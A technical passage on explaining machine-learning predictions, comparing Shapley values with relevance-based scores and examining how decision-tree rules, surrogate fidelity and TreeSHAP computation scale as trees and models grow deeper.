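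| Prediction | Usual Shapley values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant without collateral (A, B, C) | 5/12, 7/24, −1/12 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Loan applicant with all three in their favour (A, B, C) | 11/24, 1/12, 1/12 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Small tree (features 1, 2, 3) | 0, 1/12, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Online application, bank's first rule (online, each document) | 11/64, −23/192 | 0, 1/3 |

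The corrected score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. If adding a feature makes a set sufficient, the enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient set that must include the new feature, so the feature is relevant. Conversely, every relevant feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set and makes that set sufficient when added last. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so there are no negative contributions to cancel the positive ones. Renumbering the classes does not change the score, because the value function depends only on whether the prediction stays the same.

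The corrected scores also discard information. They rank A and B equally for the applicant without collateral because neither is sufficient alone, even though A alone raises the chance of approval more than B does. The scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a fact counted against the outcome. They always add up to 1, so their total does not show whether the prediction was typical or surprising. A corrected score measures how often adding a feature to a set of others makes that set guarantee the prediction, which is closer to what a rule expresses than to the usual meaning of a Shapley value.

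Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, acknowledge part of this problem. Two sets can both be insufficient while one rules out many more of the inputs that would change the prediction. Their newer scores, called AxFi, count these inputs, known as adversarial examples, but only those that change a minimal group of features.

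In the running example, any two of the three features are sufficient for the prediction, so each feature's corrected score is 1/3. Of the seven adversarial examples, one changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. AxFi weights each pair by its number of adversarial examples, and the Shapley formula splits that weight equally between the two features. The scores are 5/6 for feature 1, 1/2 for feature 2 and 1 for feature 3. Feature 3 ranks first because six of the seven examples change it. Irrelevant features still get zero because none of the examples change them.

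### Experiments with corrected scores

Marques-Silva and colleagues built a tool, nuSHAP, to estimate the corrected scores. It repeatedly adds features one at a time in a random order and records which feature makes the set sufficient. Proving sufficiency for a complex model would take too long, so nuSHAP checks it against a sample of inputs. A set counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features gets the same prediction as the explained input.

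The researchers compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They explained 50 predictions for each tabular dataset and 20 for MNIST, and gave nuSHAP the same sampled inputs SHAP had used. To measure how closely the two methods' feature rankings agreed, they used rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the rankings, and counted only the top five features.

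| Dataset | Classifier | Features | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.70 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 |
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 |
| connect_4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 |
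| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.00 |

When the researchers ranked SHAP's values by size regardless of sign, the mean for dna rose to 0.43, and the other means changed by at most 0.06.

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools. That fits the results for MNIST and coil2000, but not for iris or mux6. The overlap score cannot reach 1 with their settings, though they find it surprising that it never does. Two identical rankings score 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.97, when cut off after five features, and 0.94 when there are only four features. The highest scores for mux6 and iris were 0.97 and 0.94, so the tools ranked the leading features identically for some predictions.

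The low figures are evidence that the choice of value function matters a great deal for models with many features. They do not show that SHAP's rankings are wrong, because they only compare those rankings with nuSHAP's.

Computing scores from a sample can also deny credit to a relevant feature. Suppose the lender's sample contains no applicant with a stable income, a past default and no collateral. Everyone in the sample with a stable income then gets a loan, so A counts as sufficient by itself. The approved applicant's scores become 1, 0 and 0, so the clean record gets no credit even though it is relevant. Gaps like this are more likely when there are many features. For MNIST, nuSHAP had about 2,900 sampled images with 784 pixels each. Marques-Silva and colleagues accept that such explanations are accurate about the data but may not fully reflect the model.

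### The cost of finding irrelevant features

Any measure that gives zero to irrelevant features and only to them also identifies which features are relevant. Computing it is therefore at least as hard as deciding relevance, which Bienvenu and colleagues note is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers. So no such measure can be computed efficiently in general. They outline an alternative that counts a feature's minimal sufficient sets, weighted by size, but they expect counting those sets to be intractable for almost any interesting class of classifiers.

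The usual Shapley values avoid this barrier because they can give credit to irrelevant features. TreeSHAP computes them exactly and quickly for large tree ensembles. Nobody had found a similarly efficient exact algorithm for the corrected scores when Létoffé and colleagues wrote their 2026 overview.

nuSHAP is fast because it answers an easier question. Checking a set against a sample takes time proportional to the number of sampled inputs and features. The tool took 49 seconds per MNIST prediction, compared with 281 for SHAP, and was faster on six of the eleven datasets. With random orders, an irrelevant feature always gets exactly zero relative to the sample, but a relevant feature can get zero too if none of the orders happens to make it decisive.

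Single decision trees are an exception to the general difficulty. Each path to a different class shows which features would have to change, so an algorithm can find all the contrastive sets in time polynomial in the number of paths. Huang and colleagues prove that AxFi scores can also be computed in polynomial time for these trees. A lender whose model is a single tree could therefore compute exact scores that never credit an irrelevant feature.

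## What happens to rules as trees deepen and models grow complex?

The loan tree has four rules, each with at most three conditions. Rules for a realistic model can be far longer and more numerous, either because the surrogate tree is deeper or because the black box is more complex. The developer chooses the surrogate's depth and can reduce it if the rules become too long, but can't control the complexity of the black box, especially if a supplier owns the model. A shallow surrogate keeps the rules short, but if the black box is complex, those rules may mispredict many of its decisions.

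### Depth, rule count and fidelity

A binary tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, and each leaf gives a rule with up to d conditions. A tree can therefore produce up to 8 rules at depth 3, 32 at depth 5 and 1,024 at depth 10. In the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, readers did about equally well with trees of depth 2 and depth 3, but few people would read all the rules from a full tree of depth 10.

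A deeper tree does not always have higher fidelity. The best tree of depth 1 for the loan classifier tests only A and matches seven of the eight outputs. Adding a test on B gives a tree of depth 2 with a third rule, but its fidelity is still 7/8 because applicants with a stable income and a past default reach the same leaf, although the classifier approves those with collateral and refuses the rest. Fidelity rises to 1 only when a test on C is added at depth 3.

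In other cases fidelity improves steadily while the number of rules multiplies. Suppose another lender runs eleven pass-or-fail checks, with all combinations of results equally likely, and approves anyone who passes at least six. The checks are interchangeable, so the best tree of a given odd depth tests that many checks and predicts approval only if the applicant passes most of them.

| Depth | Rules | Fidelity |
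|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 6 | 69% |
| 5 | 20 | 75% |
| 7 | 70 | 81% |
| 9 | 252 | 88% |
| 11 | 924 | 100% |

The exact tree needs 924 rules to describe the classifier, whereas TREPAN would need only one of its "at least m of these n conditions" tests. The number of rules therefore depends on both the classifier and the kinds of test the rules may contain. Random forests classify by a similar vote among their trees, which helps explain why a single tree that exactly copies a forest can be much larger than any tree in it.

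State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, measured the effect of tree depth on real data. REASONX is a tool for querying a decision tree by treating its paths as sets of constraints. They trained a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) on the Adult census records, fitted surrogate trees of three depths to it and explained 100 predictions with each tree. They counted the conditions in each person's own rule and also counted the counterfactual rules, the paths that lead to the other class.

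| Depth of surrogate | Fidelity | Conditions in the person's rule | Counterfactual rules per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.1% | 2.98 | 4.34 |
| 4 | 94.0% | 3.15 | 7.44 |
| 5 | 94.8% | 4.17 | 14.40 |

Increasing the surrogate tree's depth from 3 to 5 removed about a third of its errors but more than tripled the number of counterfactual rules. The rule explaining the person's own decision grew by only about one condition. Depth is therefore a bigger problem for someone who wants to know every way to change a decision than for someone who wants one reason for it.

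A reader may need only the counterfactual that requires the smallest change, which REASONX can find. REASONX can also exclude changes to features such as race and sex, which reduced the average number of rules at depth 5 from 14.40 to 12.48. The smallest change fell from 0.065 at depth 3 to 0.047 at depth 4 on the researchers' distance scale, but did not shrink further at depth 5. These changes reverse the surrogate's output, but may not reverse the black box's.

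### Shallow trees for one neighbourhood

A local surrogate only has to copy the black box near one input, so it can be much simpler than a global one. When State and colleagues allowed deeper trees for the Adult data, the number of leaves in the global surrogates grew exponentially with depth. The local trees stayed much smaller, and their fidelity was already high at shallow depths.

The researchers also compared global and local surrogates on five datasets, with a maximum depth of 3 throughout.

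| Dataset | Global: fidelity | Global: conditions per rule | Local: fidelity | Local: conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 92.1% | 2.98 | 94.6% | 1.27 |
| South German Credit | 76.7% | 2.93 | 95.2% | 2.03 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 98.3% | 2.97 | 87.4% | 2.93 |
| Default Credit Card Clients | 92.1% | 3.00 | 99.4% | 2.56 |
| Australian Credit Approval | 90.5% | 2.28 | 99.1% | 1.64 |

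The local trees had shorter rules than the global trees on every dataset and higher fidelity on all but one. Fidelity improved most on South German Credit, where the global tree mispredicted nearly a quarter of the black box's outputs.

But high local fidelity can be easy to achieve. If the black box refuses every applicant in a small neighbourhood, a tree with a single leaf marked "refuse" has perfect fidelity there, but it gives no conditions for the refusal and no way to reverse it. This seems to have happened in the experiment, where the local trees for South German Credit had 95.2% fidelity but produced a counterfactual rule for only 65% of the applicants. State and colleagues attribute such failures to neighbourhoods too narrow to include a change of class. A wider neighbourhood would include one, but the tree might then need more rules.

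### Conditions that a path does not need

A rule can be shorter than the path it explains. In the loan tree that tests A, then B, then C, the path for an applicant with a stable income, a past default and collateral reads *if A, not B and C, approve*. "Not B" is unnecessary because A and C are enough for approval. The path *if A, not B and not C, refuse* does not need A either. Half of this tree's paths contain an unnecessary condition, even though no smaller tree reproduces the classifier.

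The extra conditions arise because a tree must apply its tests in some order. The test on B sends applicants with no past default to their own leaf, so every rule on the other branch includes "not B", even where B would not change the result.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that a decision-tree path can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. For example, a classifier might approve anyone who passes at least one of m checks. Whichever check the tree tests first, a pass leads to approval and a fail leaves the same problem with m − 1 checks. The longest path to approval therefore contains m − 1 fails followed by one pass, and only the pass is needed. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), had already shown that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large. The later proof applies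 even to the smallest possible tree, so a better tree-growing algorithm would not solve the problem.

Unnecessary conditions are also common in practice. The researchers grew trees on public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees had at least one unnecessary feature. Interpretable AI's trees had a maximum depth of 6, and in most cases a higher limit would have increased the share of such paths. In its tree for a lending dataset, 73% of the 23 paths had unnecessary features, and these paths covered 80% of all possible inputs. Algorithms that search for optimal small trees did no better, with unnecessary features in 55% to 75% of paths in four published examples.

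The largest reductions came from deep trees. For six complex datasets, Izza and colleagues list three paths each from trees grown by ITI. These are the results for the longest path or paths in five of them:

| Dataset | Depth of tree | Length of path | Features in the shortened rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17 | 16 | 5–8 |
| coil2000 | 12 | 10 | 2–4 |
| kddcup | 29 | 27 | 12–13 |
| ann-thyroid | 48 | 40 | 5–6 |
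| fars | 60 | 48 | 9 |

Part of the reduction probably comes from counting features instead of tests. ITI's trees can test the same feature several times on one path, and a shortened rule may still need both a lower and an upper limit for that feature. Deep trees are also often lopsided. The ann-thyroid tree has a depth of 48 but only 222 nodes, so its rules are long but not especially numerous.

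Izza and colleagues shorten a rule with the deletion test described earlier, but they apply it to the conditions on the path instead of the applicant's exact values. The shortened rule keeps conditions such as "income above €20,000", so it covers more people than a rule about one applicant's exact income. Removing the unnecessary features from a whole Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree, so computing time is no reason to show people the full path.

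Shortened rules also have drawbacks. One path can have several minimal versions, depending on which feature the algorithm tries to drop first. One coil2000 path had 39, and a reader who sees only one won't know about the others. Unlike the original paths, shortened rules can also overlap. For example, *if A and B, approve* and *if A and C, approve* both apply when A, B and C are all true.

Shortening the rules does not necessarily reduce their number either. In the example with eleven checks, 462 of the 924 rules lead to approval. Each shrinks to the six checks that the applicant passed, but every rule has a different six, so 462 rules remain. If the tree is a surrogate, the shortened rules are also exact only for the surrogate and reproduce its errors about the black box.

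### Rules for forests and boosted trees

The complexity of the black box matters most for methods that extract rules directly from it. Takemura and Inoue (2024) note in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* that an ensemble of K trees with height h has up to K × 2ʰ rules. On the Adult data, their single trees had an average of 105 candidate rules, while their random forests, with 240 trees on average, had 8,180.

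RuleFit reduced the forests to an average of 358 terms, which matched 94% of the forests' predictions. Takemura and Inoue's method, which uses a logic solver to select the best rules under constraints that the user sets, returned only one or two rules, with a fidelity of 87%. But these rules identified only a third of the people whom the forests had placed in the high-income class, compared with 96% for RuleFit. Most people in the data have lower incomes, so a rule set can miss most of the high earners and still have high fidelity.

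Takemura and Inoue also compared local rules for single trees, random forests and LightGBM's boosted trees. They used Anchors with a precision threshold of 95%, and a solver that finds exact sufficient rules for single trees and forests. Each cell below gives the average number of conditions, followed by the coverage.

| Dataset and method | Single tree | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
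| Adult, exact rule | 5.3; 0.33 | 18.8; 0.03 | not supported |
| Adult, Anchors | 3.3; 0.26 | 3.1; 0.36 | 93.6; 0.01 |
| German credit, exact rule | 3.0; 0.31 | 72.0; 0.01 | not supported |
| German credit, Anchors | 3.1; 0.27 | 4.8; 0.07 | 52.0; 0.01 |
| Taiwanese credit, exact rule | 2.9; 0.61 | 42.6; 0.04 | not supported |
| Taiwanese credit, Anchors | 2.1; 0.52 | 1.6; 0.61 | 142.0; 0.01 |

Exact rules became much longer for forests, because they have to guarantee the vote of hundreds of trees for every possible input. Their lengths are somewhat inflated because the researchers turned off the step that simplifies the rules. Even so, an exact rule that applies to 1% of applicants explains little about the decisions for anyone else. The rules from Anchors stayed short for the forests because the method allows a few exceptions.

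Anchors lost this advantage with LightGBM. Its average coverage over 13 datasets was 0.27 for single trees and 0.21 for forests, but only 0.03 for LightGBM. Takemura and Inoue suggest that the precision threshold may have forced Anchors to produce more specific rules.

The long rules could reflect a failed search by Anchors and not just the complexity of LightGBM's decisions. The Adult data have only 12 features, so a rule could have 94 conditions only if the software had split the features into many separate columns. On a dataset with 34 numerical features, the average anchor had 31 conditions. Anchors seems to have fixed almost every value, which makes a rule precise but almost useless.

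Results for another boosted-tree model support that reading and show that boosted trees do not always make anchors long. When State and colleagues applied Anchors to their XGBoost model of the Adult data, also with a 95% threshold, the rules averaged 2.66 conditions and had a coverage of 0.17. Takemura and Inoue's own method also found short rules with wide coverage for LightGBM's Adult predictions, though at lower precision. Those rules had about five conditions, a coverage of 0.79 and a precision of 0.87. A user who gets an anchor with dozens of conditions should therefore try a lower threshold or another method before concluding that the model has no simple rules.

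### Local trees for deeper networks

Neural networks contain no explicit rules to extract, so a developer has to fit a surrogate. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) tested how well local surrogates approximate a network as it gains layers. Following LIME's procedure, they changed an input at random, recorded the network's outputs and fitted a simple model to them. They measured local fidelity by the surrogate's R² against the network's outputs.

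The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had two or three hidden layers. Linear surrogates did worse, and their R² often dropped below 0.2 with three or more layers. An ordinary tree divides the inputs into rectangular blocks and gives one output for each, so it needs many blocks to follow a curved boundary.

The number of layers is only part of the explanation, because fidelity also varied widely between datasets for networks of the same size. These are the results for networks with four hidden layers:

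| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Trees were more faithful than linear surrogates on six of the eight datasets, but much less faithful on Diabetes and Ames Housing. A developer could fit both and compare their faithfulness before deciding whether to present rules or weights.

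The neural decision tree in the last column, which the researchers propose as a replacement, starts as an ordinary tree fitted to the changed inputs. The software then replaces each yes-or-no test with a smooth function, so that inputs just above and just below a threshold get similar outputs, and adjusts the whole tree to match the network more closely. The neural tree had the highest fidelity on every dataset except Ames Housing, and its R² stayed high as the networks gained layers.

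With smooth tests, an input to the new tree follows several paths to different degrees, and the output blends their leaves. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the tree remains interpretable because a reader can still trace a path from the root to a leaf, but the conditions on one path no longer determine the output. Part of the gain in fidelity therefore comes from giving up exact if-then rules.

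### A classifier with no short rules

In the example with eleven checks, a shallow tree was partly right because each check carries some information by itself. A parity classifier lacks this property. It takes n binary features and returns 1 if an even number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any single feature reverses the output.

Suppose all inputs are equally likely and a tree has fewer than n levels of tests. Each leaf then leaves at least one feature untested. Half of the inputs that reach the leaf have an even number of 1s and half have an odd number, so any prediction there is right half the time. Every such tree therefore has a fidelity of exactly 1/2, the same as guessing.

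An exact tree for the parity of n binary features has to test all n features on every path, so it needs 2ⁿ leaves. For ten features, that means 1,024 rules with ten conditions each, and each rule covers a single input. The rules can't be shortened because every condition is necessary. CART has no basis for choosing its first test, since no single test reduces the mixture of classes. Anchors has the same problem, because every rule with fewer than ten conditions has a precision of 1/2.

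A small neural network, with one hidden layer of ten units, can compute the parity of ten features. The first unit switches on if at least one feature is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output layer adds and subtracts the units in turn. Expressing the same function takes 1,024 rules, so a network's size and number of layers don't reliably indicate how many rules it needs.

Models trained on real tabular data are rarely as hard to approximate as parity. The depth-3 global surrogates of State and colleagues matched 77% to 98% of their black boxes' outputs, which would be impossible if the outputs depended mainly on parity. But parity shows that a somewhat deeper tree is not guaranteed to be more faithful.

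Shapley values for the same classifier stay short. When the output is 1, the expected output is 1/2 until the last feature is revealed, and then it rises to 1. Each feature comes last in 1/n of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of

1/n × 1/2 = 1/(2n)

With ten features, the explanation is ten values of +0.05. They are exact and easy to read, but they convey almost nothing about how the classifier works. The equal-bits model described earlier is the two-feature case. As in that case, a model that averages its ten inputs gets the same values when they are all 1.

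## What happens to Shapley values as models grow deeper?

A prediction has one Shapley value per feature, however complex the model is. The loan applicant gets three numbers whether the lender uses one small tree or a neural network with fifty layers. Wettenstein and colleagues trained two boosted-tree models on the Adult data, which have 14 features. The small model had 10 trees of depth 6 and about 400 leaves, while the large one had 1,000 trees of depth 16 and about 613,000 leaves. Each prediction from either model gets 14 Shapley values. But the values for a deeper model usually take longer to compute, and they leave out more because more features can interact.

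### The running time of TreeSHAP

For one prediction, TreeSHAP's running time grows at most in proportion to

T × L × D²

where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the greatest depth. The algorithm visits every leaf. A leaf's path can contain up to D features, and finding each one's contribution takes up to D steps, one for each possible size of feature set. This is why depth is squared.

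Going from depth 6 to depth 16 raises D² from 36 to 256, or about sevenfold. Deeper trees also tend to have more leaves, and this effect can be much larger:

| | Depth 6 | Depth 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves in a full tree | 64 | 65,536 |
| L × D² for a full tree | 2,304 | 16,777,216 |

Real trees are seldom full, and those in the large Adult model had 613 leaves on average. On an ordinary processor, TreeSHAP explained 1,000 predictions in 0.004 seconds for the small model and 7.8 seconds for the large one. The large model took about 2,000 times as long, while the formula allows for an increase of nearly 11,000 times. At this speed, a bank using the large model would need more than two hours to explain its predictions for a million customers. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2022) notes that computing SHAP values can take longer than training the model.

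The later algorithms FastTreeSHAP v2, Woodelf and Linear TreeSHAP reduce the D² to D. But the first two need a preparatory step whose computation grows exponentially with depth, and Linear TreeSHAP is vulnerable to rounding errors.

### Quadrature-TreeSHAP

In May 2026, Wettenstein and colleagues introduced Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which computes the same path-dependent values by writing each one as an integral. If each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, every order of arrival is equally likely. When a feature arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p. The feature's Shapley value is the integral of its expected contribution at time p, over all p from 0 to 1.

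For a single leaf, the expected contribution of feature i is a polynomial in p:

r × (qᵢ − 1) × Π (1 + (qⱼ − 1)p)

Here, r is the leaf's output multiplied by the share of training examples that reach the leaf. For each feature, q is 0 if the applicant fails the leaf's tests on that feature. Otherwise, q is 1 divided by the share of training examples that take the path's branch at those tests. The product runs over the other features on the path.

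In the loan tree, one leaf approves applicants with a stable income, a past default and collateral. One in eight training examples reaches it, so r is 1/8. The approved applicant passes its test on A (q = 2) but fails those on B and C (q = 0). C's polynomial is therefore

1/8 × (−1) × (1 + p)(1 − p) = −(1 − p²)/8

Its integral from 0 to 1 is −1/12. The other approval leaf does not involve C, so this is also C's Shapley value for the whole tree.

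The software computes the integral numerically with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which evaluates the polynomial at a few fixed values of p and takes a weighted average. With n points, the result is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2n − 1. C's polynomial has degree 2, so two points are enough. They are p = 0.211 and p = 0.789, with equal weights. The polynomial is −0.119 at the first and −0.047 at the second, so the integral is their average, −0.083, or −1/12.

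Eight points give exact results, apart from rounding, for paths with up to 16 different features. A deeper tree can still qualify, because paths often test the same feature more than once. One of the Adult models had a depth of 28 but tested at most 13 different features on any path. On paths with more than 16 different features, eight points give an approximation. Wettenstein and colleagues tested this on increasingly deep trees that classified images of clothing, and found no practical benefit from using more than eight points. The original TreeSHAP became unstable on these trees beyond depth 32, so its values no longer reliably added up to the right total.

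With a fixed number of points, the work at each node no longer depends on depth. The total time still grows with the number of nodes, so a deeper tree usually takes longer. The researchers compared the new method with XGBoost's existing implementations on 12 models. These are the ranges of speedups where both methods produced a result:

| Calculation | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
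| Shapley values | 1.06 to 10.59 times | 1.84 to 6.95 times |
| Interactions between pairs of features | 3.80 to 58.11 times | 0.43 to 6.65 times |

The new method was slower in three of the eleven comparisons, all for pairwise interactions on a graphics processor. For the large Adult model, the time to explain 1,000 predictions fell from 7.8 to 1.3 seconds. At that rate, the bank could explain a million in about 22 minutes.

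XGBoost now uses this method, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* lists later adjustments to the GPU version. The SHAP software passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost, so SHAP users get the faster method when they upgrade XGBoost.

### Equivalent trees with different values

Path-dependent Shapley values depend on the order of a tree's tests, even when a faster algorithm computes them, and that order can change a value's sign. Liu and colleagues construct two equivalent trees with two correlated features. The trees' average output is 7, and their output for one input is 10.

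| Calculation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, feature 1 tested first | +4.25 | −1.25 |
| Path-dependent, feature 2 tested first | −1.25 | +4.25 |
| Interventional, either tree | +1.50 | +1.50 |

A reader would conclude from the first tree's values that feature 2 lowered the output, and from the second tree's values that it raised the output.

Path-dependent and interventional Shapley values computed from the same data can differ only if some tree has more than one test, so that one test comes before another. Even in deeper trees, they agree in large samples if the features are independent.

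The difference is often substantial in practice. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models with a maximum depth of 5 on 96 datasets and measured the importance of individual features and of interactions. The path-dependent method overstated or understated a leading effect by more than 30% in 33 datasets, compared with a calculation that used all the background data. The interventional calculation, with only 100 background examples, had errors of this size in nine.

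Interventional values take longer to compute because the running time also grows with the number of background examples. Liu and colleagues timed 8,000 explanations of a model with 20 trees of depth 5, using 8,000 background examples. The path-dependent version took 0.09 seconds and the interventional version took 295 seconds. Their algorithm, FastPD, took 1.3 seconds. It sends the background examples through each tree once and stores the results, so it does not repeat that work for every prediction. It saves the most time on shallow trees, because the amount of stored information can double with each extra feature on a path.

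### Hard and easy cases in theory

These running times apply to particular algorithms. Complexity theory asks whether any efficient algorithm can exist. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare a single decision tree with an ensemble that chooses a class by vote. Their results cover both rules and Shapley values:

| Task | One tree | Voting ensemble |
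|---|---|---|
| Compute a Shapley value | polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Check whether a set of features is sufficient | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest contrastive set | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The other labels mark different levels of difficulty. None of the tasks with those labels has a polynomial-time algorithm that works in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

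For one tree, Shapley values are easier to compute than the shortest possible rule. A lender that only needs a rule without superfluous conditions doesn't have to find the shortest one, and the deletion test requires just one sufficiency check per feature. For a voting ensemble, even that check is hard, because a counterexample may depend on any combination of leaves from different trees.

For tree ensembles, the number of trees matters more than their depth. Bassan and colleagues prove that the tasks remain hard for voting ensembles even if every tree is very small. But if the number of trees is fixed, every task in the table except finding the smallest sufficient set takes polynomial time. The algorithms go through combinations of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations, while ten such trees have more than 10¹⁸. The researchers conclude that a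 few deep trees are easier to explain exactly than many shallow ones.

The results for Shapley values assume that the features are independent. Without that assumption, the difficulty of computing them also depends on the value function. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that conditional Shapley values are NP-hard to compute even for a single tree when the probabilities come from a dataset. Interventional values still take polynomial time.

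TreeSHAP is fast on thousands of trees, despite the hardness of voting ensembles, because it normally explains a score summed over the trees, such as log-odds, rather than the final label. Since the score is a sum, TreeSHAP can treat each tree separately. Marzouk and colleagues confirm that computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for summed scores but is hard for labels chosen by vote.

The points system described earlier for the loan classifier, with 2 points for A, 1 each for B and C, and approval at 3, amounts to three trees with one test each. For the approved applicant without collateral, the Shapley values are:

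| Output divided | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +1 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Label | +5/12 | +7/24 | −1/12 |

Shapley values for the label cannot be split up by tree as those for the score can, because whether one tree's points change the decision depends on how many points the other trees give. TreeSHAP's speed therefore does not help someone who needs exact Shapley values for the label of a large ensemble.

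A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum, so with independent features each Shapley value for the score takes one multiplication. But Bassan and colleagues list computing Shapley values for the classifier's label as #P-complete, although finding its smallest sufficient set of features takes only polynomial time. Rules can therefore be easier to compute than Shapley values for some models and harder for others.

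### Width and depth in neural networks

No efficient method exists for computing exact Shapley values for neural networks in general unless P = NP. Depth is not the main reason, since the problem is already hard for a single sigmoid neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Marzouk and colleagues found that the problem remains hard for networks even when one fixed reference input supplies all the missing feature values.

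In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) separate the effects of depth and width (the number of units in a layer) for binarised networks, in which every weight and unit output is −1 or +1.

| What stays fixed | Computing exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Depth | still hard, even with one hidden layer |
| Width | polynomial time, but the power can grow with the width |
| Width and sparsity | efficient even for very deep networks with many inputs |

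Sparsity here refers to each unit's threshold, R, the number of its inputs that must point the right way before it switches on. The method converts the network into a tensor train, a chain of small tables that together represent all its outputs. The conversion time grows in proportion to R^W, where W is the width, times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs. With a threshold of 3, R^W is 81 for a width of 4 but about 3.5 billion for a width of 20. Adding layers increases the time much more slowly than widening them.

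The result offers little help with existing networks, which are usually wide and not binarised. It does suggest that a developer who needs exact Shapley values could use a narrow, deep network instead of a wide, shallow one.

### Sampling error

Analysts estimate Shapley values for most networks by sampling. Extra layers slow each evaluation of the network but do not necessarily increase the number of evaluations needed, which depends heavily on how strongly the features interact.

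The parity classifier and the averaging model illustrate this. Both give each of ten features a Shapley value of 0.05 when all ten are 1. Suppose an analyst uses permutation sampling and wants a standard error of 0.005, a tenth of the true value.

| Model | Change in output when one feature switches | Random draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten inputs | 0 or 0.1 | 100 |
| Parity of ten inputs | −1, 0 or +1 | 19,900 |

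In the parity model, large positive and negative changes nearly cancel, so estimating the small remainder takes many draws. Evaluating all 1,024 possible inputs would be quicker. With 40 features, there are too many inputs to evaluate, and each Shapley value is only 0.0125. The same relative accuracy would then require about 320,000 draws, each taking up to 41 evaluations of the network.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes a newer method that reduces the error by combining sampling with trees. The method evaluates the value function on a sample of feature sets, then trains a tree ensemble such as XGBoost to predict v(S) from which features are in S. It can compute the ensemble's Shapley values exactly. To correct for the ensemble's mistakes, it divides the sample into parts, trains on all but one and estimates the remaining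 error on the part left out. Repeating this for each part removes the bias. The trees only have to approximate the value function for one prediction, and if they do this well, little is left to estimate by sampling.

### Interactions that the values leave out

Even exact Shapley values leave out more as trees deepen. In a tree, features can interact only if they appear on the same path, as a theorem by Wettenstein and colleagues implies. A tree of depth 1 has no interactions, while a tree of depth 6 can have interactions among up to six features. For an ensemble with 20 features and enough trees, the possible numbers are:

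| Maximum depth | Shapley values | Possible separate effects, including interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 210 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,350 |
| 6 | 20 | 60,459 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,047,224 |

The 210 effects at depth 2 are 20 individual effects and 190 pairwise interactions, and depth 3 adds 1,140 three-way interactions. A real model will not contain every possible interaction, but those it does contain can be important. In a depth-5 XGBoost model of California house prices, Liu and colleagues found that latitude's individual effect averaged about $94,000 in size and its interaction with longitude about $82,000. This makes sense because a location's value depends on both coordinates. The two features' Shapley values do not show these amounts separately.

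An interaction can also hide an individual effect. Liu and colleagues consider a model whose output is x₁ + 2x₁x₂. If the two features are independent and average zero, then at the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the individual effect of x₁ is +1 and the interaction is −2. The Shapley value of x₁ includes half of the interaction, so it is 0, although raising x₁ would lower the output.

A separate list of interactions quickly becomes too long to read. The clothing images have 784 features, one per pixel, and therefore 306,936 pairs of features. For the large Adult model, a Python version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP took 38 seconds to compute the interactions among triples of features for a single prediction.

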